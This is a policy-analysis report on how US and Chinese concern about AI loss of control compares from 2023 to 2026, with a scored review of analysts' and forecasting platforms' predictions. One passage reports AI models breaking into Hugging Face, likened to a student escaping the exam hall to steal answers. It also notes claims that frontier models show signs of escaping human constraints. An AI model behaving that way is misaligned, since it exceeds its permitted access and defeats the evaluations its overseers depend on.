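In August 2024 Sheehan wrote that Chinese concern was growing quickly. His article points to a narrower gap, not a reversal, because he didn't claim that China had become the more worried country. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) described the progress of that period as slow and largely limited to scientists. They gave the example of the May 2024 Geneva talks, where the American delegation included some of the government's most technical AI experts, while the Chinese delegation consisted more of diplomats, who had other priorities.

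The first of two changes in early 2025 was DeepSeek's release of R1, a model comparable to the best American ones. Until then, Western observers could treat Chinese views on loss of control as a side issue, because a country that was far behind seemed unlikely to build a dangerous system. Leahy's remark that non-Western countries posed no appreciable risk depended on that assumption. R1's release gave foreigners a reason to find out how worried people in China were, though it was not itself evidence of their concern. Much of what foreigners found was older than R1.

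The second change was in Washington. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In June the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, and in July the opening of the White House's AI plan described AI as a race.

Tse's article appeared a few weeks later. He heads a safety consultancy, so he has an interest in foreigners taking Chinese safety work seriously. Still, his comparison was fair to the two governments. In April the Politburo had called for systems to monitor AI and respond to emergencies, while American officials were dropping the language of safety.

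The comparison worked less well for companies. In *Chinese AI*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Tse himself said Chinese developers focus less than American ones on when AGI will arrive or whether AI will start improving itself, and more on practical applications. Developers who don't expect AI to improve itself rapidly have less reason to fear losing control of it that way.

The Chinese government still looked like the more worried of the two in the summer of 2026. In January the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, had published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a dialogue with Zeng Yi on why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. The day after Xi's July speech in Shanghai, ChinaTalk wrote that he had raised technical AI safety "to the highest policy agenda".

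A week later, a Chinese commentator compared the two countries directly. Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) appeared on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Zhong compared the models to an exam candidate who escapes from the hall and searches the teacher's desk for the answers. He cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that people lose control of AI completely, as well as the objection from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behavior onto machines. Zhong concluded that loss of control was no longer science fiction and that the United States, which leaves AI largely to the market, paid relatively little attention to safety. A Party outlet has obvious reasons to criticize a rival, but by then many Americans were also saying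 that their country paid too little attention to AI safety.

### September 2026

On September 9 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and, in a post that had 170 million views, accused it and OpenAI of racing to build self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, replied that AI really could kill everyone and put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10 percent. Smith (2026) reproduced both posts in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*.

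Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the leading laboratories must slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it. Amodei also wanted Washington to tighten chip controls on China and crack down on Chinese laboratories that allegedly trained their models on the outputs of American models, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). He said the "toughest dilemma" was that China might not slow down too.

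Trump dismissed the warnings in Ireland the next day. He blamed "negative forces" for raising things that wouldn't happen, but he also said "we can put guardrails", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026) reports that he then called fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax" on social media and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart, (High IQ) President".

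Chinese state media attacked the slowdown as well, for different reasons. On September 14 the Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" directed at China, and the foreign ministry condemned "fear-mongering". Four days later, the Global Times article *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) accused the companies of wanting to protect their market dominance. As evidence, it pointed out that they were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares.

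These attacks are weak evidence of whether Beijing feared loss of control. Amodei had combined the slowdown with measures that would hold back Chinese companies, and had written that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, according to People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Even a Chinese official who was terrified of runaway AI would have objected to that. The Global Times editorial itself argued that excluding China would increase the risk of loss of control. State media had also accepted a call for caution without chip controls seven weeks before Amodei's essay, when Zhong asked the world's leading AI companies to proceed prudently and add guardrails.

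The essay in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned about American models is better evidence that Chinese officials had different priorities. In it, he called for a comprehensive strengthening of AI security. He was most concerned that people would use AI to damage social stability through deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare". Cyberattacks that harvest personal data came second, and he didn't mention extinction, as Thorbecke pointed out in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Chen's ministry deals with spies and subversion, so he might have chosen those subjects even if other officials were worried about runaway AI.

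Observers disagreed that week about which country was more worried. Smith argued that "we need to make CHINA properly scared". In *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China* (2026), the investor and commentator Michael Parekh concluded that nobody in China was writing essays about catastrophe like those American laboratory leaders had published since 2024. But a Reuters report published by The Straits Times found that the Chinese authorities took the possibility of AI escaping human oversight seriously enough to plan for it.

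Parekh and Reuters could both be right, because Parekh was comparing the people who build AI and Reuters was describing a government. In mid-September, American AI executives sounded more worried than Chinese ones, but Chinese officials sounded more worried than the American president.

### What did *Qiushi* publish in November?

On November 16, *Qiushi* printed Qing Yuan's essay on the global governance of AI, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). Most of it is about familiar problems, including faked recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on city water and power systems, and military systems that leave commanders less time to decide. Qing also complains that a few rich countries have 87 percent of large AI models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital.

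In one much more dramatic sentence, Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and there could even be major *anquan* risks that threaten human survival.

Western researchers use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI improves itself faster and faster. Some Chinese readers take Qing's phrase, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). On that reading, Qing may have meant rapid progress in general. But the sentence also mentions constraints, goals and survival, so it is almost certainly about loss of control, and the double meaning of *anquan* doesn't matter here.

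Qing's proposals are much milder than the warning and don't involve slowing AI down. They include laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, the same list Xi gave in July. Qing also wants governments to set red lines but leave industry room to experiment, and condemns unnamed countries for their export controls. Because full agreement is unlikely soon, Qing recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This is a sensible way to build trust, but it would be a strange place to start for someone who thought a threat to human survival was close.

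According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. CnAISDA had already mentioned existential risks at its launch in February 2025. After the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out that September, an expert commentary on the cyberspace regulator's website described the framework's new principle as a guard against loss-of-control risks "threatening human survival and development", in Reuters' paraphrase. In less than two years, the idea moved from a scholars' association to a regulator's website and then to the Party's own journal.

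A more cautious reading, which jacquesthibs mentions, is that the essay gives the journal's own view and doesn't signal a policy change. This is compatible with Sheehan's reading. The language was new for such an outlet, but the policies were not, and the essay places no duty on any ministry or company. Its publication mainly shows that Party writers can now openly discuss a threat to human survival, which may make it easier for officials to propose stronger rules later. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the sentence on November 27, which suggests that the editors stood by it.

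### From a "hoax" to "joint guardrails"

On November 20, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", jacquesthibs reports. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) also reported that Trump had described an agreement to develop joint AI safety measures. About two months earlier, he had called fears about AI a hoax.

Trump's position changed less than those two remarks suggest. In Ireland, he had already allowed for guardrails. On September 29, about two weeks after the "hoax" posts, the White House obtained a voluntary safety commitment from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The day before he spoke of joint guardrails, he rejected global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes'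 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He seems to have accepted limits he could negotiate himself while still opposing those that others might impose.

### Counting the months

| Date | Observer | Which country seemed more worried | Months since previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Drexel and Kelley | United States | |
| August 2024 | Sheehan | No ranking, but Chinese concern growing quickly | 15 |
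| August 2025 | Tse | China | 12 |
| September 2026 | Smith, Parekh | United States | 13 |
| November 2026 | Sheehan, quoted by jacquesthibs | No ranking, but unusually strong Chinese language | 2 |

The first full reversal took 27 months and the second took 13. The November statements complicated the judgment again only two months later, but didn't clearly reverse it.

Two reversals are too few to show that opinion is changing faster and faster. The dates also depend on which texts we choose. If we start with Truss's letter in October 2023 instead of Drexel and Kelley's article, the first reversal took 22 months. If we use the Reuters report for September 2026 instead of Smith and Parekh, there was no second reversal.

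Since 2023, claims about which country is more worried about AI risk have gone out of date within about one to two years. An official who uses a judgment from 2023 to justify a policy in 2026 is probably relying on an outdated description.

### What caused each turn?

The perceived gap can change because Chinese views change, because American views change, or because observers notice different things. One way to separate these causes is to ask what people would have concluded if only one of them had changed.

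The gap narrowed between 2023 and 2024 mainly because Andrew Yao and other prominent Chinese scientists signed public warnings and the Party's leadership called for AI safety oversight. American concern was still high, so a fall in it can't explain the narrowing. But some of the apparent change came from Western analysts finding older Chinese documents late. The Beijing AI Principles had been public since 2019 and Gao Wen's paper since 2021. If more Western analysts had read them at the time, Chinese concern would have seemed to start earlier and grow more slowly.

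The change in American policy was the main cause of the reversal in 2025. If the Biden administration's approach had continued, China would still have launched CnAISDA, but few observers would have called China the more worried country on that evidence, because the American and British institutes were doing much more. Chinese steps made Tse's case easier to defend, and DeepSeek gave it a larger audience, but it could not be true of the two governments until American officials retreated from Biden's approach.

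The turn in September 2026 came from people at American AI companies. Chinese official concern had not fallen, since Xi had given his Shanghai speech only two months earlier. It is less clear whether the Americans had changed their minds or had only become more open about their worries. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, the turn was partly a change in what people at these companies said publicly, and earlier observers had underestimated how worried they were.

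Both sides changed their public language in November, but Trump and the Chinese leadership probably didn't change their beliefs much in two months. Trump had just met Xi and had a reason to present the talks as a success, and Qing's warning closely resembled what Zhong had written in July. Foreigners may have paid more attention to the November essay because it was in the printed journal and appeared three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

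The gap between Chinese and American companies seems to have changed much less than the gap between their governments. jacquesthibs reports that Chinese lab leaders now talk openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". But jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. None of the comparisons since 2023 found Chinese developers more worried than American ones. Observers who said the gap had reversed in 2025 were mostly describing governments.

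### Does Beijing tighten control when it feels strong?

In July 2025 Singer and Sheehan proposed an explanation for why Chinese AI policy keeps changing. China's leaders loosen the rules and use technology to drive growth when they think the country is behind in technology, and can reassert control when they feel strong. The economy reinforces this pattern because a government can absorb the losses from a crackdown more easily when growth is high.

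| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth around 6.5 percent | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with America or ahead in some areas | Growth of 8.4 percent in 2021 | Fines for technology companies, rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1 percent in 2022 | Softer rules, national AI law delayed |
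| Since early 2025 | Confident, after DeepSeek | Weak | Uncertain |

China's rules on generative AI are the clearest example. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published a draft that would have required all training data and outputs to be true, accurate, objective and diverse, a standard no developer could meet. Scholars publicly criticized the draft, and companies such as Baidu quietly lobbied against it. The final version in July was much softer, and the state planning agency, whose main concern is growth, was listed second among its signatories. Zhang Linghan, a leading legal scholar, summed up the mood with the Party phrase "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

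Singer and Sheehan didn't predict tighter control after DeepSeek, although the theory would imply it if technological confidence were the only factor. They pointed out that confidence and the economy were now pushing policy in opposite directions for the first time since 2017, which made Beijing's next moves harder to anticipate. Their firmest prediction was that China might feel better placed to impose controls if its economy improved.

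The events of early 2025 fit the simple version well. Provincial authorities reportedly screened DeepSeek's potential investors, some of its employees reportedly gave up their passports, and regulators adopted rules for labeling AI-generated content. But Singer and Sheehan already knew about these events when they wrote, so the events can't test the theory. The evidence from the rest of the year was mixed. In August the State Council set ambitious targets for spreading AI through the economy, and in November new content standards for public chatbots took effect.

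At least one Chinese author was still confident in 2026. Zhou Li (2026) wrote in September, in *从技术变革到全球治理*, that the gap with the American frontier kept narrowing. Zhou cited Moonshot's Kimi K3, which ranked fourth of 189 models in one independent evaluation, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 in a cybersecurity test. Huawei's Eric Xu had sounded less sure that Chinese models were so advanced. Neither speaks for the leadership, whose private assessment is the one that matters for the theory.

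The simple version predicts more control if the leadership agreed with Zhou, and there was some. Regulators issued guidelines on AI agents in May, and in July Reuters reported that they were considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk. But the three companies Zhou praised, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, all publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. A government determined to control its best AI would probably not have allowed that. The third version of the Framework also remained voluntary.

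The evidence for the simple version is therefore mixed. The fuller version is hard to test because it involves two opposing forces, so almost any combination of tightening and loosening fits it. The theory explains the years before 2025 better than it predicts the years after.

Singer and Sheehan's cycle also has limited value for predicting concern about loss of control, because by control they mostly mean control over content, data and companies. China attended the Bletchley summit and the Geneva talks when it felt furthest behind. If official interest in frontier safety followed this cycle, it would not have appeared until 2025. Fear of exclusion may explain the timing, since a country that feels weak has more reason to worry about others writing the rules. The risks themselves may matter more now. Zhong was responding to an actual break-in by AI models, which would have been alarming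 however far behind China thought it was.

If the cycle extends to safety rules, Beijing will be most tempted to relax them just after American companies pull ahead. Chinese developers would then be rushing to build equally powerful systems with fewer restrictions.

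## How well calibrated were the analysts?

Few of the people who have judged China's attitude to AI gave probabilities, so most of their record consists of verdicts on whether they were right. The table below lists 34 of these verdicts by date. One is on a judgment new to this report. On November 14, 2023, the day before Biden and Xi met in California, Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023) reported that the presidents would likely agree to formal talks on AI. They did, as Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* confirms. Whether a claim about a race was right depends on what "race" means, so for those claims the table gives the verdict on the author's main point.

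| Author | Date | Claim | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kania | Nov 2017 | The PLA won't adopt full autonomy soon | No public sign of it | Held |
| Kania | Nov 2017 | The PLA might be less reluctant to take people out of the loop | Fits any outcome | Too vague |
| Work | Nov 2017 | Authoritarian regimes will turn to full automation | No deadline | Too vague |
| Ding | Mar 2018 | Discussion of AI safety is emerging in China | Principles, a paper and norms by 2021 | Held |
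| Ding | Mar 2018 | Chinese engagement with Western safety work is low | Accurate when written | Held |
| Allen | Feb 2019 | Officials worry about an AI arms race | Later research agreed | Held |
| Allen | Feb 2019 | Leaders are pursuing military AI anyway | Still true in 2021 | Held |
| NSCAI | Mar 2021 | Chinese interest in formal talks is growing | Official talks followed | Held |
| NSCAI | Mar 2021 | Chinese pledges on autonomous weapons would likely be empty | No ban exists | Still open |
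| Schmidt | 2023 | A pause would simply benefit China | No pause | Too vague |
| Eva_B | 2023 | China has neither the resources nor the interest to compete | Chinese models close behind | Failed |
| Leahy | 2023 | No appreciable risk from non-Western countries | Chinese models close behind | Failed |
| Drexel and Kelley | May 2023 | AI accidents are a graver danger in China | No agreed measure | Too vague |
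| Drexel and Kelley | May 2023 | Much AI law serves obedience and competitiveness | Content control still dominates | Held |
| Drexel and Kelley | May 2023 | Beijing is "blithe" about technological risk | Many warnings, few duties | Mixed |
| Drexel and Kelley | May 2023 | Beijing would mishandle an AI crisis | No known crisis | Still open |
| Dowden | Oct 2023 | China will come to Bletchley | It came | Held |
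| Sunak | Oct 2023 | China's attendance isn't certain | Fits any outcome | Too vague |
| Chatham House | Oct 2023 | China may withdraw at the last minute | Fits any outcome | Too vague |
| Truss | Oct 2023 | China won't abide by what it signs | Nothing specific to break | Still open |
| Truss | Oct 2023 | China's attitude is fundamentally different | No agreed measure | Too vague |
| The National | Oct 2023 | Wu Zhaohui will probably represent China | He did | Held |
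| Shen Yi | Oct 2023 | China could hold a major AI summit of its own | It did | Held |
| South China Morning Post | Nov 2023 | Biden and Xi will pledge limits on military AI | No pledge at that meeting | Failed |
| Semafor | Nov 2023 | Biden and Xi will likely agree to AI talks | They did | Held |
| Aschenbrenner | Jun 2024 | China can compete in AI | Chinese models close behind | Held |
| Sheehan | Aug 2024 | Chinese concern is growing quickly | It reached Xi's speeches | Held |
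| Sheehan | Aug 2024 | China is unlikely to copy foreign safety institutes | CnAISDA doesn't test models | Held |
| Sheehan | Aug 2024 | Binding US-China agreements are a long shot | None so far | Held |
| Helberg | Nov 2024 | China is racing towards AGI | Companies are, with no visible state program | Mixed |
| Gwern | Nov 2024 | There is no race | Same | Mixed |
| AI Futures Project | Apr 2025 | China will nationalize AI research by mid-2026 | It did not | Failed |
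| IANS | Feb 2026 | A vice minister will probably go to New Delhi | One did | Held |
| Jie Tang | Jun 2026 | China will match Mythos by the end of 2026 | A few weeks left | Still open |

Sixteen of these judgments held, four failed and three were mixed. Four are still open, and seven were too vague to score. Of the 20 that clearly held or failed, 80 percent held, but the content of those 16 judgments makes that rate less impressive than it sounds.

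Seven of the 16 successes described the situation at the time of writing. Another four were reports or official statements by people with inside information, made no more than about two weeks before the event. Dowden, for example, knew that Beijing had accepted the invitation, but even he added that "we will wait to see everyone who actually turns up", as James and M reported for Reuters. Three more were predictions that something would not happen. The other two, by Shen and Aschenbrenner, were about what China could do, not what it would do.

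So nobody in the table made a firm and correct prediction, more than a few weeks ahead, that China would do something new. Analysts were much better at describing China than at forecasting what it would do. This is partly because they made few such forecasts, and the only clear one whose deadline has passed, the AI Futures Project's, was wrong.

### Forecasts with numbers

Few numerical forecasts have resolved. Most of these come from Metaculus, a website that combines the probabilities its users submit, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a similar project at the American research organization RAND.

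In January 2022, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the U.S. and Chinese governments would announce a continuing dialogue on emerging technologies by the end of June (*In the next six months, will U.S. and China announce the establishment*, 2022). The question drew on NSCAI's recommendation of a regular dialogue with China about AI. The 80 forecasters' final estimate was a 1 percent chance, and the governments announced no such dialogue.

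Metaculus users were confident about Chinese companies while Eva_B and Leahy were dismissing them. In May 2023, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked on the site, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026*. The 136 people who answered gave it an 83 percent chance, and it resolved yes a year later. Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027* (2024) drew 37 forecasters, who gave it an 81 percent chance, and it resolved yes after five weeks.

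Metaculus users thought a treaty between the United States and China on AI was unlikely. In *US-China AI Treaty*, 11 forecasters gave it a 1 percent chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and a 5 percent chance if it didn't. The TikTok condition was met and there was no treaty, so Metaculus scored the 1 percent forecast and annulled the 5 percent one. On a separate question without the TikTok condition, forecasters also gave a 1 percent chance of a treaty by the start of 2025. Both questions probably concern the same event, so counting both would double-count the evidence.

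Forecasters did much worse on DeepSeek. In late November 2024, the consensus forecast in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 24 percent chance that, within about a year, a Chinese model would enter the top three of Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' comparisons. That was down three points from the end of October. DeepSeek's R1 reached third place on January 23, 2025, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by*. That March, the 32 forecasters in Metaculus' *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score than all OpenAI* (2025) gave a 26.1 percent chance that a Chinese model would outrank every OpenAI model at the end of the month, and none did.

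The Brier score for the frontier laboratory is (0.83 − 1)² = 0.0289, and for the treaty it is (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001.

| Question | Forecasters | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China technology dialogue, first half of 2022 | 80 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| Frontier AI laboratory in China before 2026 | 136 | 83% | Yes | 0.0289 |
| Frontier Chinese model before 2027 | 37 | 81% | Yes | 0.0361 |
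| US-China AI treaty | 11 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| Chinese model in Chatbot Arena's top three | Not shown | 24% | Yes | 0.5776 |
| Chinese model above all of OpenAI's, March 2025 | 32 | 26.1% | No | 0.0681 |

The average Brier score is about 0.12, less than half the 0.25 that always saying 50 percent would earn. But the DeepSeek question accounts for 81 percent of the total error, and without it the average would be 0.03. The 24 percent forecast on that question was recorded two months before the event, and forecasters may have raised it before the question closed.

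### Why can't six questions establish calibration?

The forecasts fall into three pairs, with probabilities near 1, 25 and 82 percent. Neither of the events near 1 percent happened, one of the two near 25 percent did, and both of those near 82 percent did. These results are consistent with good calibration, but pairs allow only a rough check. The share of events in a pair that happen can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, so even perfectly calibrated forecasters could not have matched 25 percent.

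Badly calibrated forecasters could also have produced these results. Suppose that events to which a crowd gives a 1 percent chance happen 10 percent of the time. There would still be an 81 percent chance (0.9 × 0.9) that neither of two such events happened. A scorer would need about 60 independent questions with forecasts of 80 percent to estimate, within 10 percentage points either way, how often such events happen. Metaculus' *AI in China* series has 45 questions across all levels of confidence.

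These six are not independent either. The questions about a frontier laboratory and a frontier model were nearly the same, and two others were both based on Chatbot Arena.

A low Brier score can also be the result of luck. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 83 percent on many questions should average 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14, because some of the events won't happen. The frontier laboratory forecast scored better, at 0.0289, only because it was a single question and the likelier outcome occurred.

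The subject matter of the questions is a more serious limit. Four were about the capability of Chinese models, two were about agreements between governments, and none was about whether anyone in China worried about losing control of AI. Good scores would therefore be weak evidence that the forecasters understood Chinese attitudes.

Some open questions come closer, but their forecasts depend heavily on wording. In October 2024, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* showed a 20 percent chance by 2030. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development be*, which asks about signing, showed 35 percent with only 19 forecasters. Some of the gap makes sense because countries can sign a treaty without ratifying it, but 15 points suggests that two small groups disagreed. When asked the much narrower question of whether the two countries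 would sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030, 110 forecasters said 5 percent, according to the listing beside Metaculus' *Will top institutions participating in the UK’s global AI Safety Summit make*.

In March 2026, Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* showed a 6 percent chance that the United States and China would sign an agreement before 2027 restricting frontier AI research because of extinction risk. If they don't sign one in the next few weeks, that forecast will score 0.0036.

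### What were the traders forecasting?

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the prediction market Polymarket was taking bets on whether his administration would announce a US-China AI safety channel by May 22. A "yes" contract pays one dollar if the event happens, so its price in cents is roughly the percentage chance that bettors give the event.

Struct's *Will Trump announce a US-China AI safety channel* reports that the price moved between 38 and 65 cents within about three hours on May 13, the first day of the visit. Only seven traders had taken part, trading $72 in total, so those prices are weak evidence of what the market thought. By May 18, after Trump had left, Orrery's *Will Trump announce AI export restrictions relief for China* listed the same contract at 9 cents.

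The next day, China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Orrery's *Trump-Xi Summit* showed the contract at 100 cents by May 24, although one market in the same group was still in dispute. If the resolution was final, the 9 percent forecast scored (0.09 − 1)² = 0.83, which makes it one of the worst forecasts of Chinese behavior on AI.

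But the traders were betting on an American announcement, not on Chinese behavior. The rules required the announcement to be definitive and excluded expressions of openness. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not formally announced the dialogue, though Trump and Bessent had confirmed it informally. Bessent had called upcoming talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. A trader could have been sure on May 18 that the two governments had agreed to talk and still have bet against an announcement that met the rules, so the price partly reflected how traders expected the White House to phrase things.

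### What if nobody ever finds out?

Metaculus also worked with the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, on AI in nuclear command systems. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022), forecasters from the top 2 percent of the site gave a median probability of 20 percent that the United States would build a neural network into its nuclear command, control and communications by January 2028, and 15 percent that China would. Public reporting up to January 2038 would decide the answers.

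The forecasters thought China was more likely than the United States to use neural networks this way, because it had made AI a priority and had fewer old systems to work around. They still gave China the lower number, because they doubted that anyone outside the country would learn of it.

One forecaster estimated the chance of adoption and the chance that it would become public separately. For the United States, the estimates were 60 percent and 35 percent, which gives a combined chance of 21 percent. For China, they were 70 percent and 15 percent, which gives 10.5 percent.

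If there is no public report by 2038 that China has adopted the technology, Metaculus will resolve the question as no. By this forecaster's numbers, though, the chance that China had adopted it would fall only from 70 to 66 percent (0.595 / 0.895). A lack of reports about the United States would lower the estimate for that country more, from 60 to 49 percent. A Brier score on the Chinese question would mostly measure how well forecasters guessed whether China would keep its adoption secret.

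The question concerns a physical system, which someone could in principle inspect, but attitudes are harder to check. Even a confirmed network might only clean up a noisy signal, which counts under IST's definition, and a person would still decide whether to launch. Confirming it would provide almost no evidence about whether Chinese commanders fear losing control of AI.

### Are there patterns in the errors?

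The verdicts don't show that analysts predicted events better than motives. Seven of the 34 judgments are purely about what Chinese leaders or officials want, fear or intend. Of these, four held, one was mixed, two were too vague to judge and none failed. Of the 15 settled judgments about events and capabilities, 12 held. Those 15 are not a random sample, but even if they were, a true success rate anywhere from about 55 to 93 percent would be compatible with that result.

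Judgments about motives probably held up well because they are hard to contradict. Allen was right that officials worried about an arms race, but the confirmation is only that more people expressed the same worry. Judgments about CnAISDA were confirmed in a similar way. In February 2025, DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute* (2025) judged that China was positioning the association to take "a seat at the table". Four months later, Singer and colleagues attributed much the same motive to the government. Their agreement is useful corroboration, but no event could have settled the question of motive the way Wu's arrival at Bletchley settled whether China would attend.

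The worst results came from people who combined an event and a motive in one claim. Eva_B, Helberg and Gwern all made claims about both what China was doing and what it wanted, and none of their claims held up completely. Three cases prove little, but such claims are plausibly harder to get right because either the event or the motive can be wrong.

The analysts made timing errors in both directions. The South China Morning Post expected a nuclear pledge a year too soon, while Gwern and RAND's forecasters expected Chinese companies to take longer to catch up than they did. There are too few cases to conclude that people generally expect diplomacy too early and Chinese technology too late. The Polymarket traders are also a partial counterexample on diplomacy, since they had nearly given up on an announcement when it came.

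The two press reports from November 2023 are easier to compare, because both relied on unnamed sources and covered the same meeting. Semafor correctly predicted talks, while the South China Morning Post wrongly predicted a substantive pledge. Modest predictions like Semafor's will usually do better, because governments find it easier to agree to talk than to agree on limits.

Specialists who work directly from Chinese texts have the best record, but the difference could easily be luck. Kania, Ding and Sheehan made seven of the judgments, of which six held and one was too vague to settle. Among everyone else's settled judgments, 10 held and four failed. If the four failures were distributed at random among the 20 settled judgments, the chance that none would fall on the specialists' judgments is 1,001 in 4,845, or about 21 percent.

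The comparison also favors the specialists unfairly. Half of their successes belong to Sheehan, whose later work supplied some of the evidence for the verdicts. The specialists mostly made careful claims about the present, while Leahy and the AI Futures Project made bolder claims that were easier to get wrong. No specialist gave a numerical forecast on the questions that the Metaculus crowd answered. To find out who forecasts China better, someone would have to ask both groups the same questions.

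### Do experts usually do better than this?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran that kind of test on a large scale. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions offered three possible futures, roughly "no change", "more of this" and "less of this", and the experts gave each one a probability. On average they did little better than someone who gave all three equal odds, and worse than simple statistical rules that projected existing trends.

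Tetlock found that specialists in a region were no more accurate in their forecasts about it than well-read people from other fields. Style of thinking mattered more. He used a questionnaire to distinguish "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt all of them. The foxes were better calibrated, and the hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialty, where they had the most knowledge to use in defending a favorite theory. Experts who were often in the news also tended to be less accurate.

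The record on China fits some of Tetlock's findings. A forecast of "no change" would have matched several of the correct predictions, including Sheehan's doubts about binding agreements. Robert Work based his prediction about authoritarian regimes on a single big idea, while Ding reported evidence against his own case. But sorting these analysts into foxes and hedgehogs now would be hindsight, because we already know how their judgments turned out. Tetlock measured thinking style separately from accuracy to avoid this problem.

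Tetlock's finding about specialists conflicts less with their good record here than it might seem to, because he studied forecasts, while Ding and Sheehan mostly described what was already happening. Reading Chinese clearly helps an analyst describe a Chinese document, but it's much less clear that it helps them predict better than an informed outsider what the Politburo will do in three years.

Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. In a forecasting tournament that American intelligence funded from 2011, he and his colleagues found volunteers who were consistently accurate, mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. The best of them tended to start from how often similar events had happened and then adjust. IST's forecasters did the same when they estimated the risk of Chinese military action. But the method depends on choosing the right comparison. Before Geneva, the obvious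 comparison was Beijing's record of cancelling security talks, which was misleading.

There appears to be no comparable study of China specialists, let alone of those who follow Chinese AI policy, so nobody can say whether they are better or worse than the experts Tetlock studied. The 34 verdicts are too selective a sample to substitute for one.

### Rewriting a vague claim

Drexel and Kelley's remark that Beijing has a "blithe attitude" to technological risk received a mixed rating because it could refer to what officials say or to what they require of companies. A version that could be scored would have to specify which, as in this example: "Between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2028, will a legally binding national measure take effect in China that requires developers to test AI models for loss of control before public release?"

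Several of these words still need definitions:

- **Binding national measure:** a law, regulation or mandatory standard from the legislature, the State Council or a central agency. Drafts, guidance and city pilots don't count. A voluntary standard counts only if regulators make it a condition of approving a model.
- **Loss of control:** the text must require tests for at least one specific behavior, such as resisting shutdown, copying itself without permission or deceiving evaluators. The words *anquan* and *kekong* aren't enough.
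- **Evidence:** the official Chinese text decides, whatever an English translation says.

A good way to check such a question is to apply it to existing documents. Although the 2025 content standards are binding in practice, they would not count because they test what models say. The guidelines on agents and the third version of the Framework would not count either, because they are guidance. A reader would want these answers from a question about loss of control.

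A forecasting question about Chinese concern over loss of control is of little use unless it defines loss of control. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will China implement new national-level measures that regulate AI development* (2025) had strict rules on what counted as binding and when a measure had to take effect, but it accepted any measure on AI, including export controls. A new censorship rule could have resolved the question as yes. The question was scorable before it was suspended, but the answer would have been almost useless as evidence of concern about runaway AI.

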